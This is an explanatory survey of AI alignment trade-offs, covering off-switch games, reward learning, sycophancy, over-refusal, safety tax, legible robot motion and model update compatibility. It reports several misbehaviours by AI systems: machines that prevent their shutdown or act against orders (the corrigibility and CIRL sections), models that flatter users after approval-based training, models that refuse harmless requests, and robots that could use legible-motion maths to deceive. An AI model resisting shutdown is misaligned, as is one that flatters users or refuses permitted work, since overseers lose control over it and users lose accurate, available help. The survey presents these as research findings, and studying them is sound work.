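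Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove that the best possible machine obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a machine with a correct model of the person does better by sometimes disobeying orders that conflict with her preferences. It also obeys less as it learns more. But the proof assumes a correct model. In simulations, a machine whose model omits something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes things she doesn't care about obeys more. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards obedience for now.

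Waiting for an answer also takes time, and an emergency brake could never do it. If each question is a loss of $c$ to the owner, waiting is worth $9-11e-c$. With an owner who errs 10% of the time, that is $7.9-c$, so booking at once is better if $c$ is above 0.9.

Even a faultless person may lack something the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with a program for deleting some files. The owner knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system. The assistant knows only which system the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

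| | Program for old system | Program for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has old system | +3 | −5 |
| Owner has new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the owner's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average payoff of $(-1+5)/4=1$. If the assistant runs programs written for the old system without asking and asks only about the others, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4=7/4$. The assistant that is best for the owner therefore sometimes acts without asking her, even though both want the same thing and she reasons perfectly.

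An explanation could remove this conflict. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, she can make every decision with no loss of value. In the example, the assistant would only have to say which system the program was for. But they also prove that letting the two exchange only short messages can make the best machine defer less. Giving the person more information can have the same effect.

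### When the machine becomes confident

The machine's incentive to ask before acting shrinks as it learns. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that puts the value of a hotel booking anywhere between $-10$ and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mishears yes as no, and no as yes, with probability $q$, asking is worth only $40.5-41q$, so booking at once is better when the error rate is above about 1.2%. Neth also questions whether a machine would always value information. For example, one designed to give extra weight to the worst case can avoid evidence that might mislead it.

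Designers can't solve this by making a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that extra uncertainty strengthens the machine's incentive to wait but reduces the value of what it does, and that this value falls faster when there are more actions to choose from.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains a more serious objection from researchers at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A machine that is unsure of its objective can do better by preventing its shutdown, studying people until it has learned all it can, and then acting on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this possibility themselves, since their model makes the person's decision the only source of information about the payoff.

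One reply is that a machine that learned exactly what people wanted would do no harm, and would be right if it still judged a shutdown to be a mistake. The danger arises when the machine never considered the true preferences as a possibility, or when its method of learning misreads what people do. Russell argues that finding a correct method is still progress because it is far easier than writing the preferences down, much as a method for finding square roots is easier to state than the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that the method is probably simpler, but argues that if it is wrong, the machine will resist correction just as one with a fixed wrong objective would.

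*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of how a small error could do this. An action is worth $2-52\theta$ to the person, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its value is either 2 or $-50$. A safe alternative is worth 1. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine calculates 2 or 54. Both are above 1, so the machine takes the action whatever the person orders. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 she could gain at best. If programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, she can get 0.9 on average. That remedy relies on one small piece of code rather than on the machine's whole model of human preferences, but it fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the shutdown order works.

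The off-switch theorem therefore protects people when a machine has incomplete information about their preferences, as long as their true preferences are among the possibilities it allows for. The theorem does not apply when the method of learning is itself at fault, which is when people would most need a switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions another approach, suggested by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which developers reward deference directly during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown.

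### Learning from people's ratings

Developers of language models collect people's judgments of the models' answers and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. They do not usually give the models explicit probabilities for what people might prefer.

First they fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. If the reward model scores the answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

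$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, for example, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 73%. The loss for each comparison is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the choice the rater made. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over many thousands of comparisons.

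The language model $\pi$ then practises against these scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model $\pi_0$, with a strength $\beta$. The model that maximises the average score minus the penalty gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This procedure can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that only a small majority of raters prefer. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and 60% of raters prefer the flattering one. The fitted scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of $e^{4.05}\approx58$, and the trained model flatters about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the frank answer.

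Approval is an imperfect guide to what benefits people, because raters see an answer but seldom its consequences, and may lack the time or expertise to check it. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers under time limits, before and after the model was trained on human approval. Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks.

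Raters also differ in what they want. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a machine that serves several people by maximising the sum of their payoffs. Results from voting theory suggest that some people may gain by misrepresenting their preferences. A person has less reason to pretend to like an option if she must then put up with it, so Fickinger and colleagues examine whether this can keep people honest.

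### Flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. Users found it far too flattering. OpenAI said it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

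OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the problem. Scores on its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured approval, which the update had increased. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

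Other experiments suggest that users reward flattery even when it serves them badly. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

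Training a model to be warm can have a similar effect even when the training doesn't reward agreement. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford trained five models to answer more warmly and then asked them factual and medical questions. The warm models gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness. Models trained in the same way to sound cold showed no comparable increase in errors, so the increase probably came from the warmth rather than the extra training. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, which don't include users' false beliefs or expressions of sadness.

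### Refusing harmless requests

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can lead to over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the denial of a request that sounds harmful but is benign. A typical example is refusing to tell a programmer how to kill a process on her computer.

Researchers use test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that seem harmful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has another language model label each response to these test sets as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal as failures.

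Current models have nearly solved the older tests of over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened six models and found that they answered between 0.4% and 2.8% of the requests in XSTest with a refusal. On FalseReject, a newer set designed to be harder, the rates were between 15.2% and 45.2%. Both sets consist of requests that are easy to mistake for dangerous ones, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary users meet a refusal. On sets of requests that really were harmful, the models refused between 59.7% and 98.4%, so the companies that make them still face both errors, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones.

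Refusals can come from a separate classifier as well as from the model itself. On the hard version of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless requests sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for about 74% of the refusals, so most of them would remain even if Anthropic retrained the model never to refuse a harmless request.

### Limiting harm without refusing

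A single score for "good answers" mixes helpfulness and harm, so raters who want both have to trade one against the other in their heads. Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University separated them in 2023. Their raters judged the two qualities independently, and the researchers fitted one model for reward, $R$, and another for the cost of harm, $C$. The language model then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;E[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[C(x,y)]\leq d,$$

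where $d$ is the largest expected harm the developer will accept. In practice, the program maximises $E[R]-\lambda(E[C]-d)$. It raises the weight $\lambda$ while harm is above the limit and lowers it while harm is below, so nobody has to guess in advance how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth.

Someone still has to choose $d$, and a limit on average harm can allow serious cases. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, that a full answer to one of them does 5 units of harm, and that every other answer does none. With $d=0.02$, the limit allows 20 units of harm per 1,000 requests, or full answers to four of the ten dangerous ones. A developer who considers even one such answer unacceptable would need to limit the harm from each request or give the gravest harms a much higher weight.

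Much of the conflict comes from treating every request as a choice between full compliance and refusal. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a commercial firework might be a display technician or might be planning an attack, and the model can't tell which from the wording alone. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved away from training models to sort requests into safe and unsafe, and towards training them to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, which it calls a safe completion. For the firework question, the model can explain the general principles and refer the user to the manufacturer's instructions, but leave out the details an attacker would need.

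OpenAI's method multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. With invented scores, a full answer might earn $1\times0.2=0.2$, a bare refusal $0.1\times1=0.1$, and a careful partial answer $0.7\times0.95\approx0.67$. An answer with a safety score of zero earns zero, however helpful it is. OpenAI reported from its own tests that models trained this way were both safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful than models trained on refusals, and that their remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

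Whether a partial answer counts as a success depends on who is asking and how researchers score it. Human evaluators in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had to label an answer to a harmless request as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. By that standard, the technician with the firework received a polite refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale from 1, a full answer, to 5, where the model scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests. A partial answer scores 2. A company could therefore reduce its refusal rate on one test by switching to partial answers and see no improvement on another.

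### What safety training costs in reasoning

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with danger. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this safety tax for reasoning models. Let $J$ be a model's performance on reasoning tests, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards. The tax is the drop

$$J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)$$

if there is one, and zero if performance holds steady or improves.

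In 2025, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that safety training can greatly reduce a reasoning model's accuracy. Their open model initially gave harmful answers to about 60% of a set of dangerous requests. Training it further on short refusals cut that share to under 1%, but its average accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell by about 31 percentage points. When they instead trained the original model on safe answers that included longer reasoning, accuracy fell by about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to about 31% of the requests.

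Later work suggests that much of the loss in ability in those results came from the training data, not from an inherent trade-off with safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that developers usually take safety examples from another model or from human writers, whose reasoning style differs from that of the model being trained. Rewriting the examples to match the model's own style raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one set of refusals and by 21.2% with another dataset, compared with ordinary training on the original examples, without reducing safety. The model also lost more reasoning ability the further the examples were from its own style, which supports this explanation.

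*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) trains a model to keep both its written reasoning and its answers safe. Without the training on reasoning, 50.0% of responses to one set of attacks contained unsafe reasoning, and the method lowered that rate. Adding a penalty for responses in which either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe made the model safer still and raised its scores on all four reasoning tests.

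Both gains are improvements over other forms of safety training, so the earlier methods lost ability unnecessarily. *SAVeR²* defines the tax relative to the model before any safety training, so a method can beat its rivals by 30% and still leave the model less able than it was. Developers can measure this loss by running the same reasoning tests on the model before and after safety training.

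## Behaving in ways people can anticipate

A machine can pursue exactly what its owner wants and still be hard to work with. When two people clear a table together, each watches the other's hands and reaches for a different item. If a robot reaches for the right cup by an odd route, a person working with it may stop to see what it is doing, or reach for the same cup.

### Motion that reveals its goal

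In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictability from legibility, which are easily confused. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer the goal from the motion quickly and confidently.

Suppose two cups stand a metre ahead of a robot's hand, one 20 cm left of centre and the other 20 cm right, and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. People expect hands to take short paths, so the predictable motion is a straight line. Halfway along it, the hand is 51 cm from the right cup and 58 cm from the left, and an observer could easily be unsure which cup it will reach for. If the hand instead swings out to 30 cm right of centre by the halfway point, it is 51 cm from the right cup and 71 cm from the left, and the goal is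 much clearer.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer's guess with Bayes' rule. Let $V_G(x)$ be the lowest cost of getting from point $x$ to goal $G$. If the hand started at $S$ and is now at $Q$, and all goals seemed equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(G\mid\text{path so far})\propto e^{V_G(S)-V_G(Q)}.$$

The observer favours whichever goal the movement has brought closer. If cost is distance in units of 10 cm, the observer gives the right cup a probability of 0.68 halfway along the straight path and 0.88 halfway along the bent one. The bent path signals the robot's goal more clearly but is about 7% longer, at 109 cm instead of 102 cm.

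In this example, swinging out further always makes the goal clearer in theory, so a program that maximised legibility would send the hand absurdly far to the right. Real observers would start to think that the robot is broken or has some other goal. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how inefficient the path may become. People found exaggerated motion easier to read within that limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the goal.

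To show that it is heading right, a robot may have to pass closer to an obstacle on its right than people expect, so its motion becomes more legible partly by reducing its clearance. If a third cup stood between the other two, the most legible path to it would be straight, because a curve to either side would suggest that the robot was reaching for one of the outer cups.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct guesses, the bent paths averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Other viewers imagined a path first and then rated how well the one in the video matched it. The direct paths scored 0.8 points higher on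 this seven-point scale, though both effects were small.

For HERB, however, the direct path matched people's expectations no better than the bent one. The researchers asked five more people what path they expected HERB to take and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. A robot that moves like a person may surprise people who don't expect it to.

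These viewers only watched, but in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) went on to test such motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot. The results suggest that it improved performance as well as people's trust and comfort.

### Updates that break habits

People who work with a system for months learn where it goes wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has found that a model for predicting hospital readmissions is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting it for them.

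The compatibility of an update is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model gets right}}.$$

Suppose the old model is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new one on 90, but the new one fails on 8 of the 80 that the old one got right. Then $C=72/80=0.9$. The new model makes only ten errors, but eight of them are in cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

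The harm depends on the penalty for an error. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, a person earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer herself. A user who knows exactly where the old model works accepts its 80 correct answers and earns $3.20. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she accepts 72 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, and earns $1.60. She can earn $3.60 only after learning where the new errors are. With a fully compatible update that also gave 90 correct answers, she would have earned at least $3.20 while she learned.

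The experiment was a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so workers could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares, and not how to do the task themselves. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams scored higher when the update only removed errors, but when it also introduced new ones, they scored lower than teams whose Marvin had not improved.

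Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 records and then again on 5,000. For credit risk prediction, the AUC of a logistic regression rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but its compatibility was only 0.66, meaning the new model failed on about a third of the cases the old one had got right. For predicting deaths in hospital, compatibility was as low as 0.40.

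Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss function. If $L$ is the ordinary loss and $D$ is the same loss counted only on cases the old model got right, training minimises

$$L+\lambda D.$$

A larger $\lambda$ penalizes new errors more heavily. In tests on the three kinds of records, compatibility rose at first with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that ordinary retraining had produced models well inside the trade-off frontier, or very close to a flat part of it. Raising compatibility further reduced accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve that trade-off by fitting updates to individual users. This could help because a new error disrupts only the people who would have trusted the model in that case.

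Insisting on compatibility can also preserve a dangerous fault. The pneumonia model's low-risk predictions for asthmatic patients were usually correct according to its records. If an expert corrects the asthma curve, many of the changed predictions will count as new errors in the compatibility score. This would discourage a developer who insisted on high compatibility from making the correction.

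### Updates to language models

Companies often change their language models, and can do so without the user doing anything. Whether a new version is compatible with the old one depends on what the user, or the user's software, relies on. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of the programs GPT-4 wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Someone who copied the code by hand would hardly have noticed, but software that ran the answers automatically would have stopped working.

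In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues applied the idea of new errors to language models and found that a model retrained for a task after an update can fail on examples its predecessor got right, even when its overall score improves. Their training method reduced such failures by up to 40% in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two generations of Meta's open models. Neither study measured how people adapted to the changes, so the evidence that incompatible updates harm human teams still comes mainly from simpler classifiers.

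Measuring compatibility is also harder for a language model, because it may answer the same question differently each time. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on every question and a tester runs it twice, the second run will get right about 90% of the questions that the first run did. An unchanged model therefore has a compatibility of about 0.9 with itself, so a tester has to compare an update's score with 0.9, not 1.

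### Staying close to human play

A machine that learned by playing with copies of itself can be incompatible with people from the start. This method, called self-play, can produce very strong players, but the copies may settle on habits that no human partner shares. For example, two copies that always pass each other on the left never collide, so they never learn that people in the area pass on the right.

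One way to prevent this is to penalise the machine for departing from human choices. Let $h(a)$ be how often people choose action $a$, $u(a)$ its payoff and $\pi(a)$ the probability that the machine chooses it. The machine maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a)-k\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)},$$

where the second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its choices are from people's. The solution is

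$$\pi(a)\propto h(a)\,e^{u(a)/k}.$$

This is the same formula as in training on people's ratings, with recorded human behaviour in place of the original language model.

Suppose people choose a usual action 80% of the time and a better one 20% of the time, and the payoffs are 1 and 2:

| | Usual action | Better action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Machine, $k=1$ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
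| Machine, $k=0.25$ | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.93 |

With a small $k$, the machine nearly always takes the better action, but it never does anything that people never do, since $h(a)=0$ makes $\pi(a)=0$. This excludes bizarre moves and good ones that nobody has thought of.

The payoffs in the table assume that the partner responds as needed. If the better action has a payoff of 2 when the partner anticipates it and zero otherwise, and she anticipates it 20% of the time, its average payoff is 0.4. A machine trained only with copies of itself would still estimate the payoff at 2 and choose that action. Staying close to human play reduces the damage from this mistake, but a machine trained with a good model of people would avoid it by estimating the payoff correctly.

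In 2022, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues found that chess and Go programs using this kind of penalty predicted human moves better, and played better, than programs that relied on imitation alone. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues then applied the penalty to a version without conversation of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players must cooperate as well as compete. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, both versions of their program averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games.

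bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming*, compared other ways of making a machine act like a person. Sixty-two students herded virtual cows into a circle, each with one of three machine partners. All the partners moved in the same way, but they chose their next cow differently. One followed rules that researchers had derived from human play, such as taking the cow at the smallest angle from its current position. Another had learned by trial and error alongside the rule-following partner, and the third had learned by self-play.

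The rule-following partner took the most human-like routes, followed by the partner trained alongside it and then the self-play partner. This order is unsurprising because the rules came from people playing this kind of game. The students' own routes did not differ significantly between partners. The experiment measured likeness to human pairs rather than how quickly the teams finished, so it cannot show that the most human-like partner was the most useful.

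### Pedestrians, vehicles and social norms

People who meet at a crossing settle who goes first through small changes of speed, and rarely work out an optimal strategy. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied this with a keyboard game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both can only speed up or slow down on a fixed path. Each starts with 50 points, loses some for every change of speed, and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision leaves the driver with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. Ninety-six people played 3,456 games against each other.

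Yang and colleagues then tested five small, fast language models on 6,924 moments from these games. In each, a model controlled one player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued. A separate network, trained on the human games, estimated the chances of a collision and of the model crossing first.

Given only a description of the game, none of the models matched human coordination. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick made collisions more likely without becoming more likely to cross first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite gained priority by taking more risk. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but gave way too often. Instructing the models to put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first reduced collisions, but made the models over-cautious and less likely than human players to cross first.

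The researchers compared good and bad human games and found three patterns, which they wrote into the models' instructions:

- The outcome becomes clear early.
- One player claims priority and the other yields, instead of both doing the same.
- Both respect who has the advantage, for instance by being closer to the crossing.

They measure the clarity of the outcome with entropy. If the chances of "pedestrian first", "vehicle first" and "collision" are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the entropy is

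$$-(p_1\log_2p_1+p_2\log_2p_2+p_3\log_2p_3).$$

The entropy of three possibilities is about 1.58 bits when all are equally likely and 0.54 bits when their chances are 90%, 8% and 2%. In the best games, entropy fell quickly, much as an observer of legible motion quickly becomes sure of the goal.

With these norms in their instructions, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower collision risk than people and remained about as likely to cross first. Doubao became more likely to cross first without adding risk, and GPT-5.4-Mini gave up less priority than it did under the other instructions.

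Language models respond too slowly to play the game live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's choices and tested them with 24 new people. Pairs made up of a person and the network based on social norms had a combined score nearly four times as high as pairs with the network based on the plain description, and 43% higher than pairs of people. Their score was only 12% higher than that of pairs with the risk-averse network, which implies that those pairs also outscored pairs of people, by about 28%.

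The scoring helps explain why caution did so well. Somebody gets the 50-point bonus in every game without a collision, so a vehicle that yields gives up its own bonus but not the team's. On a real street, a car that yields too readily also delays the traffic behind it. Players could not step sideways, wave or make eye contact, and they lost points in a collision instead of being injured. They also believed the pairing scheme was the same as in the games between people, but pedestrians who know a car is driverless might learn to step out in front of it.

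One norm would need particular care outside the game. Because the pedestrian loses more in a collision, the instructions encourage the vehicle to be somewhat more assertive and the pedestrian more careful. This matches how the human players behaved, but a city might well want a driverless car to be the more careful one. Matching people's habits can conflict with what they would prefer on reflection, such as being safe.

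Networks trained only on the most successful human games scored worse than networks trained on a wider selection, probably because the successful games included no examples of recovering from a bad start. A human-anchored policy could have the same problem if its data contain only smooth interactions.

### When predictability pays

A longer path that reveals a robot's goal is worthwhile if a human partner uses the information to choose a better action, but a robot working alone gains nothing from it. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, in which a person and a machine need both an extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire. The hydrant is the item closest to the person. A machine that assumes she will go there takes the long route to the extinguisher. If she can read its intentions, the machine can do better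 by heading for the hydrant, because she will see this and fetch the extinguisher.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea in a grid game in which a person and a machine had to reach matching symbols without speaking. People who watched ordinary machines play guessed the machines' goals correctly only 55% to 60% of the time, little better than chance. They did significantly better with machines trained to make their own goals easy to infer. In another experiment, 400 people each played with one of five machines. Teams scored highest with the machine that accounted for what people would infer from its moves, beating those with a machine that had learned how people move but did not account for their reactions to it.

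In simulations, the inference-aware machine did better than the simpler one only when its partners inferred its goal. With those partners, it scored 0.77 and the simpler machine scored 0.66. With partners who paid no attention to its goal, it scored 0.58 and the simpler machine scored 0.63. If real partners were a mixture of the two types, the inference-aware machine would do better on average once more than about a third of them inferred its goal. Before making a robot take the longer path in a busy workplace, a designer should check that people have time to watch it.

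In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) studied which partner people choose as well as the score they get. A person and a machine collected moving targets for a shared total. One machine ignored the person and pursued the targets that were best for its own score. Four others followed rules meant to make them more considerate, such as not interfering with a target the person was already pursuing.

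When at most five targets were present, teams with the machine that ignored its partner scored highest, closely followed by those with a considerate machine called Omit. With up to 15 targets, Omit's teams were slightly but not significantly ahead. People had much clearer preferences, choosing Omit in 62% to 65% of its comparisons with other machines and the machine that ignored them in only 20% to 23% of its own.

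People tended to prefer machines whose scores were close to their own and, when targets were scarce, machines that took fewer targets from them. The preference did not come from understanding the machine better, because ratings of "I understood the bot's intentions" did not differ between machines. A machine that always takes the most valuable target is easy to anticipate but unpleasant to work with. In this game, considerate machines lowered the team's score very little. Yang and colleagues measured a larger benefit, but in their game failing to coordinate caused a collision instead of a missed target.

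### What actions can and cannot explain

Legible motion gives people some of the information they want from an explanation, while they can still act on it. A partner who sees early that a robot is reaching for the wrong cup can stop it before it gets there, without having to read anything or look away from the table. When a pedestrian has two seconds to decide whether to cross, a car helps more by slowing down early than by describing its plans aloud.

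But a machine's motion usually shows only what it is about to do, not why. If a robot mistakes a clean cup for a dirty one, people can see which cup it is reaching for but not that it has made a mistake, and it may do the same again. Clear motion can also mislead. Dragan notes that the mathematics of legibility extends to deception, because a robot that can calculate which goal people will infer can choose a path that suggests the wrong one.

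Speech also depends on shared expectations, so it does not automatically solve the problem. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds, so that the partner could pick out the right one. In the last ten rounds, human pairs were right 93% of the time and used descriptions of about six words, such as a short comparison with a dancer. Pairs of GPT-5 models reached 99% by rounds 31 to 40, with geometric descriptions nearly 60 words long. When a person played with GPT-5, the pair was right only about 70% of the time at the end.

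Telling GPT-5 to use short, human-like comparisons made its messages about as long as people's and improved accuracy slightly, but human-AI pairs remained well behind human pairs. Humans and AI players could each establish conventions with their own kind. A machine's spoken explanation could therefore fail as a strange movement does, because the listener misinterprets it.

Bansal and colleagues consider explaining a model update's changes to users instead of keeping the update compatible. Explanations take time with every release, and thousands of scattered changes may have no readable summary. Compatibility reduces how much people have to relearn, but a short warning, such as "less reliable for patients over 80", can still help where the new errors follow a pattern.

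Predictable behaviour helps least when a person deals with the system only once. A loan applicant has no movement to watch and no earlier decisions on which to base expectations. Even if she correctly predicted a refusal, she would still need to know which entry in her file caused it.

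## How designers choose when the goals conflict

A bank may find that the loan model with the clearest refusal letters is not the most accurate one. If both models are on the trade-off frontier, the bank cannot choose between them on test results alone and must decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. Designers usually make such decisions by adding up weighted scores, setting minimum standards, or ranking the goals in strict order of priority.

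### Weights

Suppose the bank has three models. For each, it has measured how often the model is right, how many test readers can find a planted error using the model's refusal letter, and how often the model makes a severe error, such as approving a loan that causes the borrower to lose her home.

| Model | Accuracy | Readers who pass the test | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 55% | 0.6% |
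| B | 89.5% | 80% | 0.4% |
| C | 87% | 95% | 0.7% |

If only accuracy counts, the bank picks A. If it gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and explanations a weight of 0.3, the totals are

$$A: 0.7\times91+0.3\times55=80.2,\qquad B: 86.65,\qquad C: 89.4,$$

and it picks C.

Accuracy has more than twice the weight of explanations, yet the least accurate model wins because the models differ by 40 points on explanations and by only 4 on accuracy. If the bank first rescaled each column so that the worst model scored 0 and the best scored 1, the same weights would give A 0.70, B 0.625 and C 0.30, and A would win. A committee that agrees on "70% accuracy, 30% explanation" has therefore settled little until it chooses the scales. It would do better to discuss how many points on the reader test would justify losing one point of accuracy. On the original scales, these weights put that number at about 2.3.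 C wins as long as the weight on accuracy is below about 0.86, B wins between 0.86 and 0.94, and A wins above that.

The sum also leaves out severe errors. The bank could subtract $k$ points for each percentage point of these errors, and B would overtake C once $k$ exceeded about 9.2. But however large $k$ is, sufficiently good letters can still make up for lost homes in a weighted sum.

A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. If only 65% of readers had passed the test with B's letters, B would still be more accurate than C and better explained than A. But whatever the weights on those two goals, either A or C would have a higher total than B.

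### Limits and priorities

A bank that won't trade severe errors against anything else can set a limit on them. With a maximum of 0.5%, only B remains.

With a limit on severe errors, the bank never has to state how many ordinary errors it would accept to avoid a severe one. Compared with A, B makes 20 fewer severe errors in 10,000 decisions and 170 more ordinary ones. If the bank would consider that too many ordinary errors, it has set the wrong limit, but the rule doesn't require it to check. A limit also treats a model at 0.49% as acceptable and one at 0.51% as unacceptable, although no test is likely to tell them apart. If the bank measured the severe-error rates of A and B on 10,000 past applications, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.28% to 0.52% for B and from 0.45% to 0.75% for A, so B might be over the limit and A might be under it.

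Several models may meet the limits, or none may. With a limit of 0.6%, both A and B pass, and the bank needs another rule to choose between them. If the bank also required 90% accuracy and an 80% pass rate on the reader test, no model would qualify, and it would have to relax a requirement, build a better model or leave the decisions to its staff.

With a strict order of priority, the bank compares models on its most important goal and looks at the next goal only to break a tie. It would choose B if it put severe errors first, A if it put accuracy first, and C if it put explanations first. The bank doesn't need weights, but measured rates so rarely tie that the lower goals hardly ever count. A fourth model with a severe-error rate of 0.39% and an accuracy of 75% would beat B, although in 10,000 decisions it would avoid one severe error and make 1,450 more errors overall.

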